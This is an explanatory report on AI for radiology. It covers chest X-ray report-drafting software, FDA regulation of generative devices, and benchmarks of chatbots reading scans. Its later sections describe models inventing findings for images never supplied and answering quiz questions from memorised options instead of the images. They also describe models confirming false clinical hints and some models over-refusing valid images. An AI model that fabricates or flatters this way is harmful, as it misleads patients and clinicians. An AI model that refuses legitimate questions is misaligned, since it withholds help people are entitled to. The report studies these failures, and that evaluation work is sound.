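A breakthrough designation is weak evidence that a product works. The FDA has given it to nearly 1,300 products and usually doesn't explain why a product qualified. According to Harrison.ai's announcement, only 16% of designated devices have been authorised, although the recent ones have had little time to complete the process. The designation's practical benefit is faster contact with reviewers. Blankemeier told Palmer that each round of development now takes weeks instead of months.

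### Use before authorisation

Hospitals already use these drafts in research studies approved by an institutional review board, a committee that protects participants by deciding whether a study is ethical and its risks are acceptable. The board's approval does not authorise the product for sale. Palmer reports such studies at Radiology Partners' practices and among Aidoc's customers.

Hartford HealthCare, a hospital group in Connecticut, planned to start testing First Read in its emergency departments and intensive care units in the summer of 2026. Its chief clinical innovation officer, the radiologist Barry Stein, told Palmer that clinicians in those departments are probably already the most comfortable looking at X-rays. If they see the draft before a radiologist has checked it, they could begin treatment based on a mistake the radiologist would have corrected.

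Research use can show how drafts affect real work, which tests on stored scans can't. But Radiology Partners owns Cognita and employs the radiologists who use it, so an independent evaluation would be stronger evidence. Sham Sokka, chief operating and technology officer at the imaging company DeepHealth, told Palmer that the industry was moving "incredibly fast" in deployment as well as development.

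### How much time drafts save

The makers report widely different efficiency gains. Hall (2026), in *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation*, reports that Cognita's software made interpretation 18% more efficient in preliminary internal data. Harrison.ai reports a 49% reduction in reporting time (95% confidence interval 43% to 54%) in a pilot reader study.

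In 2025, researchers at Northwestern Medicine in Chicago published a prospective study of a drafting tool built in-house. They compared about 12,000 X-rays that radiologists reported with drafts and the same number reported without. The average time was 160 seconds with drafts and 189 without, a reduction of 15.5%. The researchers did not randomise the X-rays, so other differences between the two sets could explain part of the reduction. But because the tool was in everyday use, the study is the best guide to what a busy department might gain. Saving 29 seconds on each of 100 X-rays a day would free about 48 minutes.

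Cognita's figure may be almost the same as Northwestern's. If "18% more efficient" means 18% more X-rays per hour, each one takes about 15% less time (1 − 1/1.18).

Harrison.ai's 49% time saving is harder to explain by faster writing alone. If radiologists looked at the images for as long as before, writing the report must have taken at least 49% of the original time, and more if checking the draft took any time. That may be true of some X-rays, but the radiologists may also have spent less time looking at the images. A study that timed looking and writing separately could settle this.

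A radiologist who has to correct a long draft may take longer than one who dictates a new report. Elad Walach, Aidoc's chief executive, told Palmer that a tool brings no benefit if radiologists don't trust it or if it handles only simple cases.

### Scoring a report

To score a draft, Mall and colleagues extract the findings from both the draft and a radiologist's report, match synonyms and check for contradictions. They do this because counting shared words can miss a contradiction. "There is a pneumothorax" (a collapsed lung) and "there is no pneumothorax" have opposite meanings but share nearly all their words.

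Suppose the radiologist's report has eight findings and the draft has nine, of which six match. The draft has omitted two findings and invented three. Its recall, the share of real findings it includes, is 6/8, or 75%. Its precision, the share of its own findings that are real, is 6/9, or 67%. A common way to combine them is

F1 = 2 × matches / (findings in the reference + findings in the draft) = 12/17, or 71%.

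The score is the same whether the two omissions are old rib fractures or a pneumothorax and a tumour. A useful score must also weight each error by its clinical importance, which radiologists can disagree about.

The reference report may also be incomplete, as many of the hospitals' original reports were in the Danish study of ChestLink. If the drafting software reported a real abnormality that the original radiologist had missed, it would be marked down for a false finding.

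Another approach is to ask radiologists whether they would accept the report, preferably without telling them whether a person or software wrote it. This allows a direct comparison with human reports, which are also imperfect.

### How often drafts are wrong

In the 2025 Healthcare AI Challenge, run by Mass General Brigham and the American College of Radiology, 113 participants made 2,840 evaluations of reports on 117 cases. They rated drafts by Harrison.Rad 1, an earlier model, clinically acceptable in 65.4% of evaluations, compared with 79.6% for reports by radiologists. This means they found the drafts unacceptable about 1.7 times as often. They also found the radiologists' reports unacceptable in about one in five evaluations, which shows that they were strict or that they disagreed with one another. The percentages are less precise than they would be if each evaluation had covered a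 different case.

Mall and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Hong and colleagues in the American Journal of Roentgenology, in which radiologists at Stanford, Mass General Brigham and Seoul National University Hospital compared several models. Harrison.Rad 1 had the lowest hallucination rate, at 5.7%. Google's general-purpose Gemini 2.5 had a rate of 10.8%. MAIRA-2 and MedRAX, which are specialised for chest X-rays, had rates of 19.3% and 53.8%. As with retinal software, one product's results are a poor guide to another's. If the rate is the share of reports affected, even the lowest would mean an invented finding in nearly six of every 100 drafts.

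Harrison.ai's models do very well in exams. On a simulation of the rapid-reading part of the British radiologists' fellowship exam, Harrison.Rad 1 scored 51.4 out of 60, while no other model tested reached half marks. Only 40% to 59% of human candidates pass the real exam at the first attempt. Harrison.Rad 1.5 was later the only model to pass a simulation of the exam's short cases, in a comparison that included the general-purpose models GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, which have since had successors. Exam scores are also weak evidence of whether a model invents findings or describes their position correctly in ordinary reports. Eun Kyoung Hong of Stanford, who has evaluated more than ten drafting models, told Palmer that they are generally weak at measuring findings and locating them precisely.

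The Northwestern researchers also had colleagues review 800 reports, and found no significant difference in accuracy between those written with and without AI drafts. This is reassuring about common errors, but a sample of that size could easily miss a change in the rate of rare, dangerous ones.

### Automation bias

A radiologist who receives a triage alert still has to write the report from scratch. When the software drafts the report, the radiologist has to check the draft for errors and missing findings. A missing finding is harder to notice than an error because there is no false sentence to read. Radiologists using mammography CAD had the same problem with lesions that the software had not marked.

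The makers' figures on missed disease are inconclusive. Cognita's parent company reports that the software improved detection of various findings by 16% to 65%. Harrison.ai says that, across 14 important types of finding, its drafts included an average of 63% of the abnormalities that an unaided radiologist had missed. That figure is impressive, but it doesn't show that the radiologist would have believed the draft. It also doesn't count abnormalities that the radiologist would have found but the draft omits.

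Suppose there are 100 abnormalities and an unaided radiologist misses ten (these figures are invented). The drafts contain 6.3 of the ten, and the radiologist accepts all of them. Suppose also that the drafts omit 20% of the other 90, which is 18. If the radiologist, reassured by the drafts, overlooks more than 35% of those 18, the total missed rises. If the drafts omitted only 5% of the 90, the radiologist could overlook all of those omissions and still miss fewer abnormalities than without the drafts. So the benefit depends on how complete the drafts are and how carefully the radiologist checks them, and pressure to work faster makes careful checking less likely.

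Hong worries that radiologists may dilute their expertise by accepting "some mediocre AI generated report". It would help to ask them to record their own findings before they see the draft, as the English chest X-ray programme does with its software, but this would use up much of the time saved.

### The FDA's discussion paper

On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which contains 26 questions. The paper is not guidance, and it does not propose a change in policy or tell makers what evidence to submit. It also does not address whether the agency has the legal powers to carry out the ideas it discusses. In the accompanying press release, the FDA links the work to the Trump administration's aim of using AI to bring medical products to market sooner.

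The FDA's starting point is that doctors pass exams, work under supervision and are periodically reassessed, rather than being tested on every patient they might meet. According to RAPS, the society for regulatory affairs professionals, the paper cites two recent studies that recommend regulating generative AI in a similar way because it is too broad, adaptive and opaque for current methods. The FDA would adapt the idea to device law.

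### Placing a draft on the risk grid

The paper first assesses a function's risk on a grid with two axes. One axis is what the software does. Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026) lists four positions on it, from giving information, through directing someone to act and acting under a professional's supervision, to acting alone. The other axis is how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Starting antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection is less risky than starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke, even when the software has the same degree of autonomy.

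Sentences in the same chest X-ray report can belong in different squares. The table shows one way to place four sentences from a single imaginary draft.

| Sentence in the draft | What it does | Harm if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| "Old healed fracture of the left sixth rib." | Gives information | Usually limited |
| "The feeding tube ends in the stomach." | Gives information | Severe, because staff may feed the patient through a tube that is in the lung |
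| "New lung nodule. CT recommended." | Directs action | Serious, if the nodule is a cancer with a different appearance or position from the one described |
| "Pneumonia in the right lower lobe." | Perhaps supervised action, since the FDA counts assigning a diagnosis as acting | Serious |

The FDA would judge a sentence in a draft report by its effect. According to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026), leaving out the word "recommended" would not necessarily make the sentence less directive. A reviewer could reasonably assess the product by its most dangerous sentence, but the maker could reply that a radiologist checks every sentence. How much weight that check should carry depends on automation bias, the tendency to trust software output too readily, so the question is empirical as well as legal.

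Covington notes that the paper does not specify how much evidence each part of the grid would require or how the grid relates to device classes I, II and III. A company therefore cannot yet use the grid to work out the requirements for its report-drafting software.

### Ten things to test

The next step is benchmarking, or testing the product outside patient care. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) lists ten elements, and the FDA and the maker would choose among them based on the product's use and risk. The right-hand column below suggests how each might apply to software that drafts chest X-ray reports.

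| Element | Possible test for a chest X-ray drafter |
|---|---|
| Recognising emergencies | Does the draft put a large pneumothorax first and mark it as urgent? |
| Staying within scope | Does the software decline to report a knee X-ray, without also refusing blurred but usable chest images? |
| Expressing uncertainty | Does it describe a faint shadow as uncertain? |
| Clinical knowledge | Does its advice on a nodule follow current guidelines? |
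| Gathering and analysing information | Does it use the patient's history and keep looking after the first abnormality? |
| Measurement | Are the size of a nodule and the position of a tube correct? |
| Communication | Can a tired radiologist easily see what needs checking? |
| Reliability | Does the same X-ray produce the same findings twice? |
| Results for different groups | Does it miss more disease in women or in patients from ethnic minorities? |
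| Acting safely as an agent | If it can order a CT scan, does it wait for approval? |

The maker would set the passing scores in advance, and the graders would have to be independent of both the maker and the developer of the underlying model. The FDA suggests that another language model could do the grading if it is equally independent, which would make it affordable to score many thousands of drafts. But the grading model would need careful checking, given the errors that language models made in the study of head CT reports.

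Innolitics likes the idea of a common exam because reviewers could compare scores between products. The FDA recognises that public benchmarks have drawbacks, including that a model may have been trained on the test cases. This is a real risk for software that drafts chest X-ray reports, because developers train on the same few public collections that researchers use for testing.

In *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026), the regulatory adviser Adrienne Lenz sees less novelty in the proposal. Makers already have to verify and validate their devices, and the new names may cause confusion. Lenz also points out that the proposal discusses acceptance criteria without explaining how a maker should specify what a product with such variable output is supposed to do. Before setting a pass mark for report-drafting software, someone would have to decide which findings a good report must contain.

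### Five levels of clinical confirmation

A product that passes its benchmarks could still fail in a hospital, so the paper describes five ways to test it in conditions closer to practice. From the least to the most demanding, they are:

1. running the software on data from past patients
2. shadow deployment, or shadow mode, on new cases
3. encounters with actors who play patients
4. having clinicians judge its output on real cases
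5. a prospective study, which may be a randomised trial.

The fifth method, which uses actors, would be little use for a chest X-ray drafter, because the software never talks to patients. The first two methods could measure omissions and invented findings at modest cost, and in the fourth, radiologists could compare drafts with human reports without knowing which was which. None of these methods would reveal automation bias, because nobody would be using the draft to write a real report. To measure that bias, the maker would need a reader study or a prospective trial. The LungIMPACT design, which switched prioritisation on and off on random days, would suit such a trial well.

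The FDA also asks what a generative device should be compared with, and suggests either the consensus of a panel of qualified clinicians or a median clinician in practice. The choice could determine whether drafting software passes. Software that did as well as the hospitals' own reports in the Danish study would match an ordinary radiologist, but by the expert readers' standard it would miss about one critical X-ray in 15. Its mistakes might also be worse than a radiologist's, as another product's were when Plesner's group set it to miss as many important findings as radiologists did.

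### More monitoring for less certainty

The most consequential proposal is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before a product is sold if its maker monitors it more closely afterwards. The law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) attributes this to the difficulty of fully testing open-ended systems in advance. The maker could repeat the benchmarks regularly, have independent clinicians check a sample of real outputs, and watch for drift.

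If a test of n drafts finds no serious errors, the upper 95% confidence limit on the true rate is roughly 3/n. The rate could still be as high as 1% after 300 drafts without a serious error, or 0.1% after 3,000. Suppose the FDA accepted the smaller test and radiologists used the product on 100,000 X-rays a month. At a rate of 1%, about 1,000 drafts a month would contain a serious error, and patients would depend on the radiologists to catch them.

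Clinicians who review samples of drafts would be slow to detect a change in the error rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in serious errors from 1% to 2%, they would need about 2,300 drafts from before the change and 2,300 from after it. One hospital could take weeks to produce that many, so makers would do better to combine data from many hospitals. Report-drafting software is easier to monitor in one respect, because each correction by a radiologist records a possible error. However, automation bias can lead radiologists to accept errors, which then leave no correction, so independent reviewers would still have to look at the images.

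Innolitics strongly supports the trade. It argues that a study before sale tests only one version on one group of patients and can bankrupt a company before it has earned anything, while monitoring also catches failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics sells regulatory and engineering services to makers of these devices, but its argument is somewhat persuasive for software that keeps changing. However, patients can be harmed by errors that are discovered only after launch. NHS trusts have also struggled to monitor their chest X-ray tools, which is another reason for caution.

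Lenz doubts that the FDA would do this. The agency has said that data collected after a product is sold could make up for some uncertainty, but in Lenz's experience it has been reluctant to accept this. Stronger monitoring might also require new legal powers.

Another proposal concerns makers that build on someone else's model. The model's developer could file confidential information with the FDA, including the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, its known failures in health care, and a commitment to announce updates. This could help with report-drafting software, since even a specialised product may start from a general language model, and an unannounced change to that model could alter how the software words a doubtful finding. A predetermined change control plan could cover some updates, but Hall Render notes that makers may struggle to specify them in advance. Filing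 would be voluntary, and the FDA asks what would make it worthwhile, given developers' "limited incentive to disclose".

### What the comments asked for

RAPS's *GenAI* reports that the FDA received more than 500 comments, with widely differing advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that the commenters included patients, providers and device companies.

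Groups representing providers wanted the makers to be responsible for safety and performance, arguing that makers are best equipped to evaluate their own products. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, describes this as a lobbying campaign. The groups' position is easy to understand for report drafting. A radiologist who signs a report normally takes responsibility for it, but the software saves time only if the radiologist does less work on each report. Full liability would discourage radiologists from approving drafts quickly, which might protect patients but would reduce the time savings that hospitals are paying for.

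Business groups were more concerned about the burden of regulation. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce supports the two-axis grid but wants the FDA to refine it and exclude software that is not legally a medical device. The Chamber warns that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access to useful tools or discourage investment. According to RAPS, the device makers' association AdvaMed opposed using outside laboratories to check generative products in an earlier consultation, arguing that the laboratories would duplicate the FDA's work and might not understand the products well enough.

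Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that she welcomed the focus on monitoring because current standards are too loose. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but says they do not always do so.

### The first generative device

The government said in September 2026 that the FDA had authorised no generative device. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* had earlier stated, more cautiously, that the agency did not appear to have authorised one. No such authorisation was publicly known by early December. DeepHealth's chest X-ray product, cleared in September, is built on a foundation model, but it marks suspected abnormalities and does not write a report. In late November, Harrison.ai still described its report-drafting software as for investigational use only.

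Software from the company UpDoc seems to contradict this. It follows up with patients between appointments, using a language model to talk to them. The FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route on 23 December 2025, nine months before the government's statement, so timing does not explain the discrepancy.

The most likely explanation is what the language model does in the product. Innolitics describes UpDoc's software as conversation on the outside and a "deterministic protocol on the inside", under a clinician's supervision. The model can phrase a question in many ways, but fixed rules determine the medical result. If so, the FDA does not count a device as generative unless the model composes its medical output. Someone who counts any device containing a language model could fairly call UpDoc's the first.

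A report drafter can't easily copy this design, because its text is the medical output. A maker could have the software choose from a fixed list of findings and fill in standard sentences, but drafting would then lose much of its usefulness. First Read's designation suggests a compromise, in which the maker tests the software and makes claims for it on a few dangerous findings, and the software describes them in more fluent text. The FDA would still have to decide how to handle anything else the draft might mention.

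Formal policy may come too late to help with that decision. Covington notes that the FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and its main guidance years later. In the meantime, the agency made policy through individual decisions, and it approved the first change control plans in 2020, before Congress had given it explicit authority. It could set policy on report-drafting software the same way. No authorised product drafts whole reports, so the first would probably need a De Novo decision or premarket approval. A De Novo decision would also open the easier 510(k) route to later products of this kind, as Viz.ai's did for triage software.

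That gives companies a reason to wait for someone else to go first. "No one really wants to be the guinea pig," the lawyer Suzanne Levy Friedman told MedTech Dive. Walach, whose company already has a designation, said guidance would be helpful but not critical. Microsoft was due to end support for PowerScribe 360, a widely used dictation program, in the summer of 2026. Palmer reports that practices choosing a replacement were asking which vendors would be able to offer drafted reports.

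## ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini: general-purpose models reading scans

Anyone can upload a picture of a scan to a general-purpose model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini, and ask what it shows. These models have quickly become more accurate. In August 2025 the best model in one test scored 30% on a set of hard cases, while radiologists scored 83%. By mid-July 2026 the most accurate model nearly matched radiologists on a larger set, though every model scored well below them when the scoring deducted points for confident mistakes.

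### Radiology's Last Exam

Both sets of cases belong to Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE), a test from the CRASH Lab at Ashoka University in India. *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, which had 50 images. Radiologists and trainees from several institutions submitted cases, and two experienced radiologists chose among them, looking for difficult cases with a single clear diagnosis that a reader could reach from the image alone. They also searched the web to check that the images were not in public datasets.

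Four board-certified radiologists and four trainees read the cases. The researchers gave the same images to five models, three times each, through their public web interfaces. They told each model to name the single most specific diagnosis, without explanation or statement of uncertainty. An exact match scored 1, a partly correct answer 0.5 and a wrong one 0.

| Reader | All 50 cases | CT (24) | MRI (13) | X-ray (13) |
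|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 83% | 79% | 98% | 89% |
| Trainees | 45% | 57% | 58% | 53% |
| GPT-5 | 30% | 22% | 45% | 31% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29% | 29% | 35% | 22% |
| OpenAI o3 | 23% | 19% | 33% | 22% |
| Grok-4 | 12% | 8% | 23% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 1% | 1% | 0% | 3% |

The trainees' overall score of 45% is inconsistent with the other scores in their row. They scored 57%, 58% and 53% on the three kinds of scan, an average of about 56%. The overall score also conflicts with the paper's breakdown by part of the body, where trainees scored between 52% and 59% in every category.

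In November 2025 the lab ran Google's new Gemini 3 Pro on the same 50 cases. It scored 51% through the web interface and averaged 57% over three runs through Google's programming interface. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) reported the result in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. If the trainees really averaged 56%, the model roughly matched them rather than surpassing them. Even if they averaged 45%, the six-point lead of the 51% score could be due to chance, because the margin of error for that score on 50 cases is about 14 points either way. The improvement over GPT-5's 30%, in three months, is much harder to attribute to chance.

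Acute appendicitis was one of the cases that Gemini 3 Pro got right and GPT-5 got wrong. GPT-5's written reasoning went back and forth between Crohn's disease and intussusception, in which one section of bowel slides into another, and ended with intussusception. Gemini 3 Pro correctly located the appendix, described its swelling and the inflamed fat around it, and ruled out five similar conditions. Aidoc's body CT product caught 97.9% of appendicitis cases in the company's own test. The two results aren't comparable, because the RadLE case was chosen for its difficulty, but they show that in 2025 a leading general-purpose model could fail on a disease that specialised software usually catches.

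### When confident mistakes cost points

The first RadLE did not allow readers to express doubt, so a model lost nothing by guessing. In the second version, with 200 cases and 16 models, readers rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 4 or answer "I don't know", according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*. A correct answer at full confidence earns 10 points, a wrong one at full confidence loses 10, and "I don't know" scores zero, so the maximum score is 2,000.

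If a reader has a probability p of being right, the expected score for an answer at full confidence is

10p − 10(1 − p) = 20p − 10.

This is positive only if p is above one half, so a reader who is less sure than that should decline. Suppose, using invented figures, that one model answers all 200 cases at full confidence, while another identifies and declines many of its doubtful cases.

| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy | Score |
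|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 110 | 90 | 0 | 55% | 200 |
| Declines doubtful cases | 100 | 30 | 70 | 50% | 700 |

The second model has a lower accuracy and more than three times the score.

In the test, the radiologists scored 988.7 and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro was the most accurate model and almost matched the radiologists on accuracy. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 was best at skipping the cases it was likely to get wrong. Most open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and most models trained specifically for medicine did badly. They attempted nearly every case and often gave wrong answers with medium or high confidence.

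The radiologists got less than half of the available points, so these cases were hard for them too. The ranking also depends on the size of the penalty. RadLE deducts as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, which is reasonable for a general test, but a missed stroke is worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan. A heavier penalty would favour the models that decline to answer more often.

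Even so, the models have improved quickly. Anthropic's model scored 1% on the first version in August 2025, and less than a year later another Anthropic model led the second. Morton reports similar progress in *LLMs perform well on Japanese radiology board exam*, with o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro doing far better in 2025 than earlier models did in a study from June 2024.

The leading models in the second RadLE have since had successors, and the lab plans to test new models as they come out. For recent models, the best evidence on reading images comes from outside medicine. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 24 November 2026) reports results for 18 models on 544 tasks that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The top five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but their average fell to 85.8%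 when they had to succeed consistently across closely related versions of a task. Errors of visual perception, a skill radiology depends on heavily, made up 73% of all wrong answers, and giving the models more time to reason helped much less with these than with text.

### Right answers without the picture

A model can do well on a medical image quiz without using the images. In *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025, published in Nature Medicine in 2026), Gu, Fu and colleagues tested six models on image questions from the New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA, with and without the images. Without the images, GPT-5's score fell from 80.9% to 67.6% on the New England Journal of Medicine questions. On the JAMA questions, it fell only from 86.6% to 82.9%, so the text alone was evidently enough to answer many of the questions.

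The researchers then picked 175 questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. Each had five options, so guessing would give 20%. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them. The older GPT-4o scored 3.4% without them because it usually refused to answer, which earned it the lowest score even though refusing would have been the right response in a clinic.

To find out how GPT-5 scored 37.7% without the images, Gu and colleagues replaced the wrong options with irrelevant ones from other questions. Its score without the images dropped to 20%, the same as chance. It had probably been relying on the original set of options, either because certain diagnoses tend to appear together as choices or because the questions were in its training data. With the images, the same change raised its score to 90.9%, since the irrelevant options were easy to rule out.

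In another test, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and replaced each image with one that matched a different option, so that a formerly wrong answer became the right one. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They interpret this as a sign that the models rely on learned links between pictures and answers, though they accept that the new images may have been harder. The result also shows that GPT-5 was using the image at least about half the time, because a model that ignored the images would have kept its old answers and got almost every swapped question wrong.

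### Findings from scans that do not exist

When asked about an image that isn't attached, many models describe one anyway. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, call this the mirage effect, as distinct from ordinary hallucination, in which a model adds false details to an image it has received. They asked models questions about images in 20 subject areas without supplying the images. All the leading models they tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, gave confident descriptions more than 60% of the time on average. The rate rose to 90–100% for most models when the researchers added extra instructions commonly used in tests.

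The invented scans tend to show disease. Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times for a diagnosis from each of five kinds of image that were never provided, including a chest X-ray and a brain MRI. "Normal" was among the most common answers, but diseases together were far more common. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. A patient whose upload fails without an error message could therefore get a frightening diagnosis that isn't based on any image.

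The effect also undermines the benchmarks. Across six widely used image benchmarks, four models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy when Asadi and colleagues withheld the images. Some of that accuracy is luck, since guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, and the researchers do not subtract it. Their most convincing experiment avoids this problem. They trained a small text-only model on the questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of questions about chest X-rays, without the X-rays. On questions it had not seen, it outperformed every leading model and beat radiologists by more than ten percentage points. ReXVQA scores are therefore weak evidence of who reads X-rays best.

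The likely cause is that training nearly always pairs a question about an image with a real image, so the model never learns what to do when the image is missing. *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (October 2026) reports that training ten models to handle this case cut the share of invented answers from 45–88% to 3–18%. The models stopped describing blank images. The remaining errors occurred when the model received a real image of the right type but not the one the question was about. In a hospital, that would mean answering a question about one patient from another patient's scan, which is harder to notice than a blank image. The training also made the models refuse some questions about valid images.

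Misleading text can cause similar errors even when the right image is present. *Benchmarking VLM Medical Hallucination Across 5 Modalities* (Cao and Peng, 2026) tested ten models on questions that contained an explicit but false clinical claim. Their average accuracy was 15.8%, and the best model reached 38%. Most of the models were small and none was recent, so current chatbots may do better. Still, people who upload their own scans often mention what they are afraid of, and a model that follows such hints could confirm a fear that the image doesn't support.

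### General-purpose and medically tuned models

On several benchmarks, models with extra medical training do not beat general-purpose ones at reading medical images. In *KorMedMCQA-V*, Choi, Bae and colleagues (2026) tested more than 50 models on 1,534 image questions from the Korean medical licensing exam. The best general-purpose model with open weights scored 83.7%, and the best medically tuned one scored 66.1%. Gemini 3 Pro, whose weights are not public, scored 96.9%.

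Most of the 17.6-point gap comes from the age and design of the underlying models. The medically tuned model, Lingshu-32B, is the general-purpose Qwen2.5-VL-32B with further medical training, while the winning model is from the next Qwen generation.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B (general-purpose) | 63.0% |
| Lingshu-32B (the same model with medical training) | 66.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B (next generation) | 76.5% |
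| Qwen3-VL-32B, version that reasons step by step | 83.7% |

Medical training added about three points, moving to a new generation of the general-purpose model added about 13, and step-by-step reasoning added another seven. A developer who gave the newest model the same medical training might well take the lead again, although the gain from such training varies. The larger version of Google's MedGemma did no better than the model it was built from (56.8% against 57.3%), while a revised small version gained ten points.

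Yang, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Multi-Turn Multimodal Diagnostic Reasoning on Challenging Real-World Clinical Cases*, found a similar pattern. Medical training helped the small model in most specialties but did not consistently help the large one, which gained no advantage from it in radiology.

"Medically tuned" here means a research model that answers written questions about any medical picture, so this result doesn't show that chatbots beat the imaging software that regulators have authorised. No regulator has cleared Lingshu for any use. Scaida, the bleeding alert, couldn't be tested on the Korean exam because it gives only one of two answers about one kind of scan. The exam also doesn't measure how often a reader would raise a false alarm on a thousand ordinary head scans, which a hospital needs to know about Scaida. The Korean questions came from publicly available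 exams held between 2012 and 2023, so some may have been in the models' training data.

### Comparisons on ordinary scans

The most useful study would run a chatbot and a cleared product on the same unselected hospital scans. The closest existing comparisons lack either a cleared product or current chatbots.

*NeuroVLM-Bench* (Trojachanec Dineva, Andonov and colleagues, 2026) cites a comparison on complete head CT scans, which found that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, none of them trained for the task, could do worse than conventional image-recognition networks trained on such scans. Many cleared devices use networks of the same general kind, but the ones in the comparison were research models, and all three chatbots are now several generations old.

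Trojachanec Dineva and colleagues tested 20 models on single images from brain scans, including normal ones. The models were nearly perfect at telling CT from MRI and at recognising the angle of the image. They were fairly reliable on tumours, less so on strokes, and poor on multiple sclerosis and rare abnormalities. The study also cites an experiment in which models still gave the original diagnosis after researchers digitally erased the visible disease from brain scans.

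In a chest X-ray study by Hong and colleagues, Harrison.ai's specialised model, Harrison.Rad, hallucinated less than Gemini 2.5. Harrison.ai's *Domain beats generalist where it counts* reports that, on 212 chest X-rays, radiologists accepted up to 75.5% of the specialised model's reports and between 16% and 57% of those from the other three systems. This supports the company's case that specialisation still improves performance, although the other two specialised models in Hong's study hallucinated more than Gemini. Harrison.Rad has no clearance, so this isn't a comparison with an authorised device.

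### Why quiz cases are a poor guide

Quiz results can make a model look worse than it would be in ordinary work, because editors publish unusual cases. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MedReaMM*, collected 625 such cases, mostly from leading medical journals, and asked 23 models for a ranked list of ten possible diagnoses. Most models listed the correct diagnosis in fewer than half of the cases. Yang and colleagues used 1,089 published case reports, most of them in radiology, and revealed the information to the models step by step. GPT-5 did best but was completely right in only 34% of cases. Hospitals mostly see normal scans and common diseases, and a model that can't identify a rare tumour may still recognise pneumonia.

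The scoring method can also make a large difference. In Wei and colleagues' test, GPT-4.1 had the main diagnosis on its list in 58.1% of cases when the researchers matched disease codes, but in 46.4% when they scored the same answers by comparing the meaning of the words.

In other ways, quizzes make models look better than they are. Each case in the first RadLE had a disease to find, and a person had already chosen the one image that showed it. A real CT scan can contain hundreds of images, and much of a radiologist's skill lies in finding the few that matter. A quiz without normal scans also can't measure false alarms. A model that named a disease on every scan could get full marks on such a quiz, but on 1,000 head scans of which 100 showed bleeding, it would raise 900 false alarms.

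An exam is a less reliable guide to ordinary ability for a model than for a doctor, because a doctor who can solve hard cases can nearly always solve easy ones, and a model may not. *Construct Validity of Frontier Large Language Models on 4 Spanish Health Professions* (García-Hidalgo, 2026) compared models with human candidates on the January 2026 exams for specialist training in Spain. The best model got 94.8% of 839 questions right, but how hard a question was for people correlated only loosely (0.40) with how hard it was for the models.

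The models also did worse on questions with images, where their odds of a correct answer were about a third of those on other questions. A model that got 95% of the other questions right would get about 86% of the image questions right. The image questions may have been harder, but an overall score of 94.8% does not show the difference.

A test using written records gave a similar result. Medical Economics' *Medical AI scores high on exams but stumbles on real patient care* (2026) reports that top models can score about 92 on medical exams, while the best result on BRIDGE, a benchmark built from real clinical text, was 44.8%. BRIDGE also sets different tasks from the exams, so the switch from tidy questions to messy records doesn't explain the whole gap. BRIDGE includes no scans, but radiologists use records as well as images, and a model would have to handle both.

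### Image analysis and the decision-support exemption

In section 3060 of the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress exempted some clinical decision support software from device regulation. The exemption covers software that gives recommendations to a health professional who can independently check the reasons for them. It does not cover software that analyses medical images, even if that software gives clear reasons for its results.

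The FDA published revised guidance on the exemption on 6 January 2026. According to ACR, the FDA still oversees any function that analyses medical images to produce diagnostic recommendations. Its authority also generally covers online AI services that interpret images directly for consumers. Software that reads a patient's written record and suggests a single appropriate option to a doctor may be exempt if it meets the other conditions. A tool that suggests the next step from a radiologist's written report might therefore need no authorisation, but it would need it to make the same suggestion from the scan.

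ChatGPT does not become an unauthorised device just because someone uploads an X-ray. The exemption only matters for software that would otherwise be a device, and that depends on its intended use. A website that invites people to upload an MRI scan for a reading has declared a medical purpose, but a company that sells an assistant for writing, programming and answering questions has not, even though the assistant will read the same scan.

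OpenAI's usage policies, as revised in October 2025, forbid using its services for tailored medical advice without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional. In January 2026, the company launched ChatGPT Health, a version of ChatGPT for personal health questions, and said it was not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

It is unclear how far such statements protect a company, because they are only part of the evidence of intended use. A product with "Health" in its name is harder to present as a general assistant than ChatGPT. But OpenAI can argue that explaining medical information is different from diagnosing a patient, and that a model able to discuss any photograph will inevitably be able to discuss an X-ray. OpenAI could train the model to decline all scans, but then it couldn't help a medical student with a scan from a textbook.

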